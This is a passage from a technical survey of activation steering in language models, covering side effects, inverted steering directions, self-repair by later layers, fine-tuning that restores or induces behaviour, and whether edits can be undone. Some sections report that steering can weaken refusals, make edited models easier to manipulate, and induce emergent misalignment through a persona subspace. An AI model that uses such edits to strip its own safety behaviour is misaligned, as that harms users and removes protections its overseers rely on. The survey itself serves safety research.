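The intended effect was almost the same on new questions, so most failures came from the accuracy limit. Some of these failures may be due to sampling error, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within that limit. If an edit changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is still more than 1 point below zero.

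### What each measure misses

An edit can ruin long answers while barely changing multiple-choice accuracy, because a multiple-choice answer usually depends on one token and a long answer on hundreds. If an edit adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it ruins 0.1% of one-token answers but 39% of 500-token answers. Multiple-choice tests also compare only the listed options, so they can fail to detect that the model has become likely to write something else.

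In Raj's cases with a 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics, which needs a written solution, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each case used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 6.6%. However, perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it is a poor measure of rare but serious mistakes. It is also unreliable when measured on the model's own output, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

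Raj collected 288 sets of three answers to the same prompt, one unedited and one steered in each of two directions. In 12 sets, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these sets before a language model rated the rest, so the ratings leave out the worst failures.

The intended effect also needs testing in free text. The hallucination vectors worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions, but in free-text answers both directions raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

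Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, plotted effect against damage for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. They averaged eleven measures of damage, covering fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. No activation edit expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage on this average. However, an average loss of 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.05 on every measure, or 0.55 on one with no loss on the others. The methods included addition and Spherical Steering, but not plain projection or reflection.

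They also tested vectors estimated from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, adding the difference of means expressed the concept about as strongly as in English. But relevance fell by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26, so testing only in English would have missed more than half of the damage.

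Evaluations should also test safety separately. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that an edited model can pass checks of general ability and ordinary safety but still be easier to manipulate than before.

### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one safety behavior changes others, using *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025. They tested three methods that add a vector and two that project one out, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The methods targeted refusals, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. The benchmark's 18 datasets fall into nine groups and also cover social behavior, reasoning, honesty, morality and political views.

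Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target group:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Improvements raise entanglement as much as losses do, and one large change raises it more than several small ones with the same total. An edit that changes one of ten scores by 0.30 has an entanglement of 0.095, while an edit that changes all ten by 0.03 has an entanglement of 0.03.

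Scores on social behaviors, such as sycophancy and favoring particular brands, fell the most, by up to 76 points. Weakening refusals lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26 points. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25 points to the right or 28 points to the left, depending on the model and method.

Reasoning scores changed little, but the tests were unlikely to detect text that gets worse gradually as the model writes. In the 2025 version, Siu and colleagues generated one token for multiple-choice questions and at most 64 for everything else. Edited models often gave invalid answers to the political questions, and these formatting failures could have been mistaken for changes of opinion, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers instead.

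The 2025 version also divided each method's intended effect by its entanglement. The table gives these ratios for Qwen-2.5-7B, where higher is better.

| Method | Edit | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Addition | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| PCA | Addition | 0.57 | 5.18 |
| LAT | Addition | 0.89 | 8.70 |
| DIM | Projection to zero | 0.49 | 6.76 |
| ACE | Projection to a reference | 1.16 | 2.09 |

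Neither addition nor projection was consistently better. For bias, the three additions differed from one another more than the best addition differed from the best projection. The methods estimate their directions differently and edit different layers and tokens, so the table can't isolate the effect of the edit itself. The ratio can also favor weak edits. A gain of 2 points with an entanglement of 0.25 has a ratio of 8, while a gain of 30 with an entanglement of 10 has a ratio of 3. LAT had a high ratio for bias, but its effect was small.

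These results depend on a filter that rejected any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Adding a gate reversed much of the increase without weakening the intended effect, except for bias. Siu and colleagues suspect that the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the gate, so the gate applied the edit too often.

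### Forecasting side effects

Testing every edit on every behavior requires many evaluations. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects and then tried to predict them from the unedited model. They defined 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, and estimated a difference-of-means direction for each. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behavior.

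They added each of these directions at five strengths, all below the point where the text became incoherent, while the model answered 96 prompts. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors. Each model produced about 128,000 answers.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones.

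Steering one behavior often affected a second behavior differently than steering the second affected the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same whichever behavior is steered. The best version of it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

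Ong and colleagues' forecast uses two things learned from fewer than 2,100 unedited answers per model. The first is a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers after the edit from activations at the edited layer. The second is a linear classifier for each behavior at the later layer, with weights r. The predicted effect of direction v on that behavior is

(Wv)·r

Including W can change the sign of the prediction. Suppose v = (1,0) and r = (−0.2,1). Their dot product is −0.2, which suggests that the edit suppresses the behavior. But if the layers in between turn v into Wv = (0.9,0.5), the dot product with r becomes −0.18 + 0.5 = 0.32, which suggests that the edit strengthens it.

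The size of a side effect depended mainly on the affected behavior. Some behaviors changed under almost any edit, and ranking behaviors by their average change under other edits identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. The sign of a side effect depended on both the edit and the affected behavior. Among the 10% of side effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

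The forecast did less well at ranking side effects. For new steering directions, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.35 to 0.39. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity, and 0.83 to 0.91 between two halves of the measured data. Ong and colleagues scored the forecast only on the behaviors that their classifiers recognized well, which were 37 to 46 of the 67. The forecast can help researchers decide what to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

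### Overlapping directions and unusual activations

The simplest explanation for side effects is overlap between concept directions. In the first section's example, the directions for toxicity and bluntness had a dot product of 0.1, so adding −6 times the toxicity direction lowers the bluntness scores of both the toxic and the civil activation by 0.6. Reflection about zero lowers the toxic activation's bluntness score by 0.8 and raises the civil one's by 0.2, and projection changes each by half as much. Addition therefore shifts the bluntness of all text, while projection and reflection change it most for activations whose toxicity scores are farthest from zero.

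Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from overlap between directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes changes in safety to overlap between steering vectors and the part of activation space that represents refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that removing one direction from a steering vector restored safety with little loss of the intended effect. But Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its measured effect on refusals. Raj compared directions for seven behaviors and found that their cosine similarity was weakly related to the sign of side effects and almost unrelated to their size.

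These results are compatible. If the added vector is long, even a small component along another direction can matter a great deal. For example, a vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.05 to another direction moves activations by 5 along that direction. Later layers also transform the edit, as in the example with W. A low cosine similarity at the edited layer is therefore weak evidence that an edit is safe.

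The second mechanism is that an edit can give activations an unusual length or position, such as the scores 23 standard deviations below average in the section on projection. Raj found that damage to prediction on ordinary text correlated at 0.82 with the added vector's length relative to a typical activation. But a longer vector also moves overlapping concepts further, so this correlation doesn't show which mechanism caused the damage. Comparing the damage from real and random vectors of equal length would help distinguish them. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random directions had almost no effect on behavior, which suggests that at moderate strengths, overlap matters more.

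### Disturbed attention

An edit can also shift a model's attention to the wrong parts of its prompt. In each attention head, a token has a query vector q, and each token j it can attend to has a key vector kⱼ. The attention score for token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of q. The model turns these scores into weights that sum to 1.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied edits that add a vector λr to the queries. This changes the score of token j by λr·kⱼ/√d. Raising all the scores equally leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter:

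change in the gap between tokens i and j = λr·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d

Suppose an attention head puts 80% of its weight on the few tokens that contain the answer. If the edit lowers those tokens' scores by 2 relative to all the others, their share drops to 35%. Luo and colleagues found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it away. In one case, a steered model's output included a complaint that the price of a pizza was missing from a mathematics problem, although the price was in the prompt.

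Preventing all changes in attention doesn't work, because adding a vector to the queries has no other way to affect the model. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, prevents only shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones:

1. Run the unedited model on ordinary tasks and record which tokens receive 80% of each head's attention.
2. Subtract the keys of the other tokens from the keys of these tokens, and find the main directions of the differences.
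3. Project these directions out of the steering vector.
4. Use the projected vector in the 20% of heads where the original would disturb attention most, and the original vector elsewhere.

SKOP projects the steering vector, not the activation, so it is still a form of addition. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns are averages over four steering tasks, including truthfulness.

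| Edit | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Addition to the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Addition to queries | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Addition to queries with SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Rotation (Angular Steering) | 56.9 | 19.5 | 59.2 | 60.5 |

Adding to queries had similar effects on all four steering tasks with and without SKOP, so comparing the two comes close to a matched-effect test. On the three tests above and a test of common sense, scores fell by an average of 33 points without SKOP and 4 points with it. Disturbed attention therefore seems to cause most of the damage from this kind of edit.

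The other rows aren't matched for intended effect. Luo and colleagues used the strength with the largest intended effect for each method, and rotation changed truthfulness much less than the additions did. At that strength, addition to the residual stream reduced accuracy on science questions to about the level of guessing. Raj used the same method on the same model and others, and usually kept losses on the same science test within 3 points. The damage from this method depends heavily on the strength used.

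Long prompts made the problem worse. Luo and colleagues asked the model to find facts hidden in prompts of about 16,000 tokens while steering it to put its answers in quotation marks. It found 97.8% of the facts without steering, 72.6% with addition to queries and 88.2% with SKOP. A test using only short prompts would have missed most of this loss, since both steered versions found 99.5% of the facts at 2,000 tokens.

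Changes in attention weights may matter less for the intended effect of edits to the residual stream, which also change values (the information that attention copies between tokens) and the inputs to MLPs. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), keeping the attention weights as they were without the edit barely weakened a steering vector's intended effect. The experiment didn't measure damage to other abilities, and that damage could still depend on changes in attention weights.

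### What to expect from each edit

For addition, overlap should cause most of the damage at moderate strengths, and unusual activations should cause most of it at high strengths. Ong and colleagues found many side effects at strengths that left the text intact, which supports the first claim. Repetition and poor perplexity at high strengths are consistent with the second, although disturbed attention could contribute to both problems.

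Projection to a sensible boundary keeps activations within their usual range, so it should do damage mainly by removing information that the direction shares with other concepts. The clearest evidence comes from the chest X-rays, where erasing information about tubes also made collapsed lungs harder to detect.

Reflection reverses the information that a direction shares with other concepts, instead of erasing it as projection does, so it moves those concepts' scores twice as far. Much of the damage that strong plain reflection did in the MidSteer experiments may come from moving activations to unusual positions. Gated reflection did little damage in the honesty experiment.

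The damage from rotation should depend mostly on how much unrelated abilities overlap with the rotation plane and how much information the rotation removes at right angles to the concept. The perplexity tests in the section on rotation suggest that this loss of information matters for large rotations.

The attention formula also suggests that the edits affect attention differently, although no experiment here tests this. If we ignore rescaling and the encoding of token positions, adding the same vector to every activation shifts all the keys equally. This shift doesn't change the attention weights, so uniform addition should disturb attention only through the queries. Projection removes differences between keys along v, so a head that uses those differences to attend to toxic words could no longer do so. Reflection reverses the differences, which could make the same head attend to civil words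 instead. A gate can create new differences, because it changes the keys of some tokens and not others. Measuring how much attention the important tokens keep under each edit, with the edits matched for effect, would show whether a gate that protects neutral text also disturbs how the model processes a mixed prompt.

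## Testing whether the behaviour stays changed

An edit with few side effects is useless if it doesn't reliably change the behaviour it targets. The formulas determine how an edit changes an activation's score, but that change can fail to produce the intended change in the text in four ways.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The direction detects the concept but doesn't drive the behavior | Add the vector at positive and negative strengths and check that the behavior rises and falls with it |
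| The behavior uses several directions | Add the directions where the behavior is absent, and project them out where it is present |
| The effect doesn't carry over to new prompts | Count the new prompts on which the behavior moves the wrong way, as well as averaging the effect |
| Later layers or further training restore the behavior | Measure the concept at every later layer and throughout long answers, then fine-tune the model and test again |

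### Directions that steer backwards

A direction can separate two sets of text almost perfectly and still push the model's output the opposite way when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many such directions in the outputs of single attention heads. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts, including truthfulness, wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards). For each head that detected a concept well, they added the difference of means at more than 40 strengths, from −200 to 200, and ignored strengths at which the output broke down. One Qwen head detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of its vector made the model less wealth-seeking.

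Such directions aren't rare. In Gemma, 529 head directions detected a concept well, but only 95 of them steadily changed the multiple-choice score by at least 0.1 in the expected direction. Another 85 did so in the opposite direction, and 349 did neither. Inversion was less common in the outputs of whole layers, where most steering takes place. Of the 91 layer directions that detected a concept well, 13 worked as expected and 4 worked backwards, none of them strongly. The other 74 did neither, so accurate detection was a poor sign of control even for whole layers.

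Generating and scoring text at many strengths would reveal an inverted direction, but this is slow for hundreds of heads. Torop and colleagues instead add the vector to one head and check the scores of later heads that also detect the concept. If those scores fall, the direction is probably inverted. This check correctly classified 82% of 90 selected directions. For 128 heads, it took 2.6 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 127 hours for generating the text.

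Inference-Time Intervention pushes every head it selects toward the concept, which steers some of them in the wrong direction. Flipping the sign in the heads the check flagged improved the results in 27 of 30 tests. In one test, the aim was to make Gemma decline more requests, and a judge rated its answers from 1 to 4. The rating was 2.45 without an edit, 2.48 with the original method, 2.73 without the flagged heads and 3.18 with the sign flipped in those heads.

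Torop and colleagues also tested whether inversion occurs only with addition. They used Activation Transport, an earlier method that learns two affine maps for each head, one to promote a concept and one to suppress it. They swapped the two maps in the heads that the addition check had flagged. The swap improved both promotion and suppression in all three models, though they tried only one concept per model. On Qwen, the myopia rating was 1.76 without an edit. Promotion raised it to 1.83 with the original maps and to 2.54 after the swap. Inversion therefore seems to be a property of the head rather than of one kind of edit, although they didn't test projection, reflection or rotation.

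Flipping the sign of v can't repair projection or reflection. The flip also reverses the signs of the score ρ and the boundary m, so the changes cancel in h − β(ρ − m)v and the edit stays the same. The gate, which selects the activations to edit, can still change. If a direction for honesty works backwards, a gated reflection would have to edit the activations that look honest instead of those that look dishonest.

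Another quick check works for concepts that have a characteristic word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplies the direction by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token, and checks whether the target word gets a high score. This measure's rank correlation with how well steering worked was 0.63 to 0.92 across layers and 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts.

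### How many directions a behavior needs

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the behaviour appear on prompts that don't normally produce it. Projecting the direction out tests whether it is also necessary. If the behaviour remains, the model has another way to produce it.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose an activation's two coordinates are its scores along two directions related to a behaviour. The table shows the effect of editing only the first direction under three possible rules for when the behaviour appears.

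| The behavior appears if | Add 5 to (0,0) | Project (4,4) to zero | Reflect (4,4) about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either score is above 3 | (5,0): appears | (0,4): remains | (−4,4): remains |
| Both scores are above 3 | (5,0): doesn't appear | (0,4): stops | (−4,4): stops |
| The sum is above 3 | (5,0): appears | (0,4): remains | (−4,4): stops |

Under the sum rule, reflection stops the behaviour even though the first direction isn't necessary for it, because that direction's reversed score cancels the other direction's score. A successful reflection is therefore weaker evidence of necessity than a successful projection.

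Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used both tests to count the directions a behaviour needs. They looked for the smallest number at which addition reliably produces the behaviour and projection reliably suppresses it, with little gain from using more. They tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One direction was enough to control refusals in one context, but five weren't enough in another, where the prompt told the model to decline everything.

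In the second context, using more than three directions improved addition little in the larger model, and projection hardly worked. In the smaller model, projection changed the behaviour but also made the text incoherent.

The behaviour may need more than five directions, but these failures could also have other causes. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for addition but used a default setting for projection. They also computed the directions for this context from the last token of finished replies. Those directions might represent what the model has just written without having caused it, in which case using more of them wouldn't help.

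### Is the absence of a concept the same as its opposite?

In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) compared projection with flipping, the kind of edit AlterRep uses, in five chat models. Projection left activations between the two clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster and changed the models' behaviour more. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

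The positions alone don't support this, because they follow from the formulas for projection and reflection. The difference in behaviour is more informative, but it has simpler explanations. Reflection moves an activation about twice as far as projection does, and under the sum rule above, only the longer move stops the behaviour.

Projecting onto the mean of the opposite cluster would help separate these explanations, because it puts activations in that cluster without reversing the differences between them. If it changed behaviour as much as flipping does, the final position would matter rather than the reversal. Trying edit strengths between 1 and 2 would show whether the behaviour changes gradually or only once activations reach the other cluster.

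The examples used to find the direction determine what lies between the clusters. With positive and negative reviews, the middle could plausibly represent a neutral opinion. With toxic and civil text, the civil cluster already represents the absence of toxicity, so an activation halfway between the clusters may represent mildly toxic text or just be unusual. A direction can also lead from a neutral state to a concept without reaching the concept's opposite. The vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt, which left a hateful sentence hateful, may be an example. Including the opposite in the training data is therefore safer when the goal is to reverse a concept.

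### Prompts on which steering fails

Adding a steering vector can increase a behaviour on average but still fail on many questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) estimated steering vectors for 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using 250 pairs of answers for each set. Adding these vectors to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat increased the intended behaviour on average on 500 other questions per set. But the intended answer became less likely on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

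Two measurements on the training examples predicted which vectors would be reliable. The first is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector, which shows how well the differences agree. For example, the differences (5,1) and (5,−1) give the same mean vector, (5,0), as (5,10) and (5,−10), but the average similarity is 0.98 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. The second measurement is the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by the square root of the groups' average variance. If toxic scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and civil scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, this gives 5/√2.5, or about 3.2. Vectors with higher values on either measurement had larger effects and shifted answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

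Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none produced clearly better steering. The instructions and examples did make the individual activation differences agree more. So although agreement helps to identify behaviors that are hard to steer, increasing it doesn't seem to make them easier to steer. Vectors for the same behavior from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same sets of questions. The problem may therefore lie in how the model represents those behaviors.

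Results in open-ended text are no better. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently, and they excluded cases in which the unedited model already expressed the concept. Depending on the model and the type of vector, 11–23% of answers succeeded. These figures average over all steering strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can do.

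The range of useful strengths varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Success rates were lowest for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, at 7–15%. Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether an edit would be too weak, successful or too strong. For difference-of-means vectors and new concepts, its F1 score averaged about 0.72 across the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough to abandon many bad settings early, but not to replace testing the full answers.

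Both studies tested only addition. The honesty experiments provide some evidence that the effects of gated projection and reflection transfer, since one direction improved honesty in several quite different settings.

### Later layers that weaken an edit

Later layers can undo part of an edit before it reaches the output. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and compared the stream with that of an unedited run at each later layer. The two streams became more similar, and the difference between them along the added vector shrank exponentially. The shrinking difference is the stronger evidence that later layers undo the edit, since it means their outputs partly canceled the vector. The growing similarity is only weak evidence, because later layers add to the stream and make a fixed edit proportionally smaller even if they cancel none of it.

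In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate for the removal of earlier ones. The model doesn't have to detect an edit to do this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes the compensation to connections that are already active in the unedited model, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that layers correct one another during ordinary use, several times on nearly every token.

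This kind of opposition can weaken an edit without reversing it. Suppose a later head always adds −0.4 times the toxicity score. Without an edit, a score of 4 becomes 2.4. If a reflection changes the score to −4, the head adds 1.6 and the score becomes −2.4, so the edit is weaker but still works. Restoring the concept requires information that the edit missed. If another token also carries the concept and attention copies 3 units of it back, a projected score of 0 becomes 3, while the reflected score rises from −2.4 to only 0.6.

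One can test whether an edit persists by training a new classifier at each later layer of the edited model. Measuring along the original direction isn't enough, because later layers may represent the edit, or the concept, along a different direction. The behaviour also needs measuring, since a falling score doesn't prove that the effect has gone.

Models can also recover while writing, which a test that stops after the first sentence would miss. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic using features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with remarks such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the edit was still active. Smaller models did this less often.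 Switching off 26 features linked to these recoveries reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

### Further training

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied edits built into a model's weights and found that later fine-tuning could restore the original behaviour while reversing, on average, less than 0.3% of the edit. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is still changed.

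If an edit stays active during training, the model may learn to work around it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyzes this for projection. Suppose the training task depends on a concept x, and the projection has just erased it. The model's errors now vary with x. In a simplified model with squared error, training pushes earlier layers to write x along the remaining directions, with a force roughly proportional to

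k Cov(g,x)

where g is an earlier layer's input and k is how strongly the correct output depends on x. The push is zero only if the task doesn't need the concept or g has no linear relationship with it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found no such workaround in an experiment on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can cause. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one. The main directions of the difference between the model's activations in the two cases formed a "persona subspace" of at most four directions at each of three layers.

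Nadaf then projected this subspace out throughout harmful fine-tuning, but not during testing. In a separate test, Nadaf applied the projection only while an already fine-tuned, misaligned model wrote its answers.

| When the projection was active | No projection | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training only | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| At run time only | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

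Projection during training prevented all of the measured misalignment, while projection at run time removed about a third of it (95% confidence interval 17–52%). Even after a second pass through the training data with projection, only 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without it. The subspace therefore seems necessary for the misalignment to form, but not for all of it to be expressed afterwards. Nadaf notes that projection at run time may also simply be a weaker operation.

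Adding one direction from the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none at comparable strengths. Adding the direction is therefore enough to cause misaligned answers, even though removing the whole subspace at run time leaves most of the misalignment in place. This resembles the "either score" rule in the earlier table.

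The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on (the rate fell from 90% to 0%), so the projection may have blocked the harmful lesson altogether instead of stopping it from spreading to other topics. The random subspace had the same number of directions but probably contained much less of a typical activation, so it was a weaker edit. All the results come from one model.

Adding a vector during training can make the unwanted behaviour more common. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered two Qwen2.5 models away from a misaligned persona while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Adding random vectors didn't raise the rate. In another test, projecting out a model's own persona direction cut the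 rate from 21% to 10%.

The slopes from the first section may explain why. During training, the error signal flows backward through the edit, which multiplies the signal's component along v by the edit's slope. Addition has a slope of 1, so the signal passes through unchanged. If the edit subtracts 6 from a score that the task rewards, earlier layers can learn to compensate by adding 6, and the extra 6 remains when the edit is removed. Projection has a slope of 0, so earlier layers get no signal through it to write along v. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also attribute the backfire to compensation.

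By the same reasoning, steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training should reduce its need to learn the trait. Drake and Eberstadt cite 2025 work by Runjin Chen and colleagues that used this method to prevent models from acquiring traits.

### Which edits have faced these tests

Addition has the most evidence, and rotation has the least.

| Possible failure | Addition | Projection | Reflection | Rotation |
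|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction doesn't drive the behavior | Yes, including inverted directions | Not for inverted directions | At each layer, for grammar | None known |
| Several directions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by flipping several scores | None known |
| New prompts | Yes, on many concepts | For honesty, with a gate | For honesty, with a gate | Mostly new questions from the same benchmarks |
| Later layers restore the concept | Yes | Mostly by deleting model components | None known | None known |
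| Further training | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |

Reflection could behave very differently from projection during training because its slope of −1 would reverse the error signal along v. A task that rewards toxic text would then push the layers before the edit toward civil scores. Removing the reflection after training might leave the model less toxic than before, but a model that kept the reflection would have learned to produce toxic text through it.

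## Undoing an edit and building it into the weights

Reversing an edit can mean switching it off, computing the original activation from the edited one, or retracting what the model wrote while the edit was active. Addition, projection, reflection and rotation differ only in the second sense.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use the first sense, asking whether one can undo a change without lasting side effects on the model. They rate steering as reversible and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. By this standard, even projection to zero is reversible, because the weights never change.

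Switching an edit off in the middle of a conversation doesn't fully restore the model, because the answers it wrote under the edit remain in its context. Most software also caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and in layers after the edited one, these come from edited activations until they are recomputed. Switching the edit off also can't take back text that a user has already read or acted on.

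### The inverse formulas

Subtracting αv undoes the addition of αv. For projection, reflection and everything between them, an edit of strength β multiplies an activation's distance from the boundary by 1 − β. A second edit of strength γ multiplies it by 1 − γ, so the original score comes back if

(1 − γ)(1 − β) = 1, which gives γ = β/(β − 1)

Reflection has β = 2, so γ is also 2 and a second reflection undoes the first. A half-strength projection has β = ½, so γ is −1, and an edit of that strength undoes the projection by doubling the distance from the boundary. Full projection has β = 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no inverse.

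The same formula covers the whitened edits, so applying LEACE-Switch a second time undoes it. *LEACE* notes that applying its edit twice gives the same result as applying it once. An edit with this property has no inverse unless it leaves every activation unchanged, because it sends an activation and its edited version to the same point. MidSteer also had no inverse in the earlier example, since it sent both the horse and the motorcycle to (0,2).

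An edit just short of full projection has an inverse, but the inverse is of little practical use. Undoing the edit divides both the distance from the boundary and any rounding error by 1 − β. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. In the earlier example, the average toxicity scores are 47 and 53 and the boundary is at 50. The table shows what happens to a score of 53 if the score is the activation's first coordinate.

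| Edit strength β | Score after the edit | Stored as | Strength that undoes it | Score recovered | Rounding error grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | −1 | 53 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 50.3 | 50.25 | −9 | 52.5 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 50.03 | 50 | −99 | 50 | 100 times |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | none | – | – |
| 2 | 47 | 47 | 2 | 53 | 1 time |

At a strength of 0.99, a civil score of 47 becomes 49.97, which the computer also stores as 50. This rounding erases the difference between the two classes, which the formula could recover without rounding.

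Rotating the activation back by the same angle in the same plane undoes a rotation by a fixed angle. Rotation to a target angle, as in Angular Steering, has no inverse because it can send different activations to the same point. For example, with a target of 180 degrees, (4,3) and (3,4) both become (−5,0).

A gate can also make an edit impossible to undo. Gated reflection about zero sends the toxic activation (4,3) to (−4,3) but leaves a civil activation at (−4,3) unchanged, so both end up at the same point. Gated addition has the same problem. A gated edit with a strength below 1 can be undone because it never moves an activation across the boundary, so you can still tell from the activation's side whether the gate edited it.

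Storing a little extra information makes any of these edits invertible. Gated reflection needs one bit per activation to record whether the gate applied the edit. Full projection needs the old score, and a turn to a target angle needs the old angle. The score and the angle are each a single number, while the whole activation has perhaps 4,096.

### Erasing a concept with maps that have inverses

If an edit has an inverse, a classifier can apply that inverse and then read the concept as before. So an edit that hides a concept from every classifier can't be invertible, which means it loses information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that, at best, the edited activation keeps all the information that the original contains beyond its class.

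*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes edits that reach this limit if the class of every activation is known. Each class has its own invertible map, and all the maps lead to the same distribution.

In the earlier example of matching the spread, toxic scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and civil scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Here we also assume that both are Gaussian. Subtracting the class's mean from each score and dividing by the class's standard deviation turns both a toxic score of 8 and a civil score of 1 into 2. The two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart. But anyone who knows the class can recover the original score.

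In this framework, switching a concept means erasing it with one class's map and restoring it with the other class's inverse. This gives a counterfactual representation, an estimate of what the activation would have been if the text had belonged to the other class. For example, the toxic map changes the toxic score of 8 to 2, and the civil inverse then changes 2 to 1. Singh and colleagues' edit, which matches means and covariances, gave the same result for this score.

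The labeled version of LEACE is the simplest edit that someone who knows the label can undo, by subtracting the vector it added. It matches only the class means, while MUtE tries to match the whole class distributions. MUtE rotates all activations together, reshapes each coordinate into a standard Gaussian separately for each class, and repeats these two steps for 70 to 150 rounds in the main experiments.

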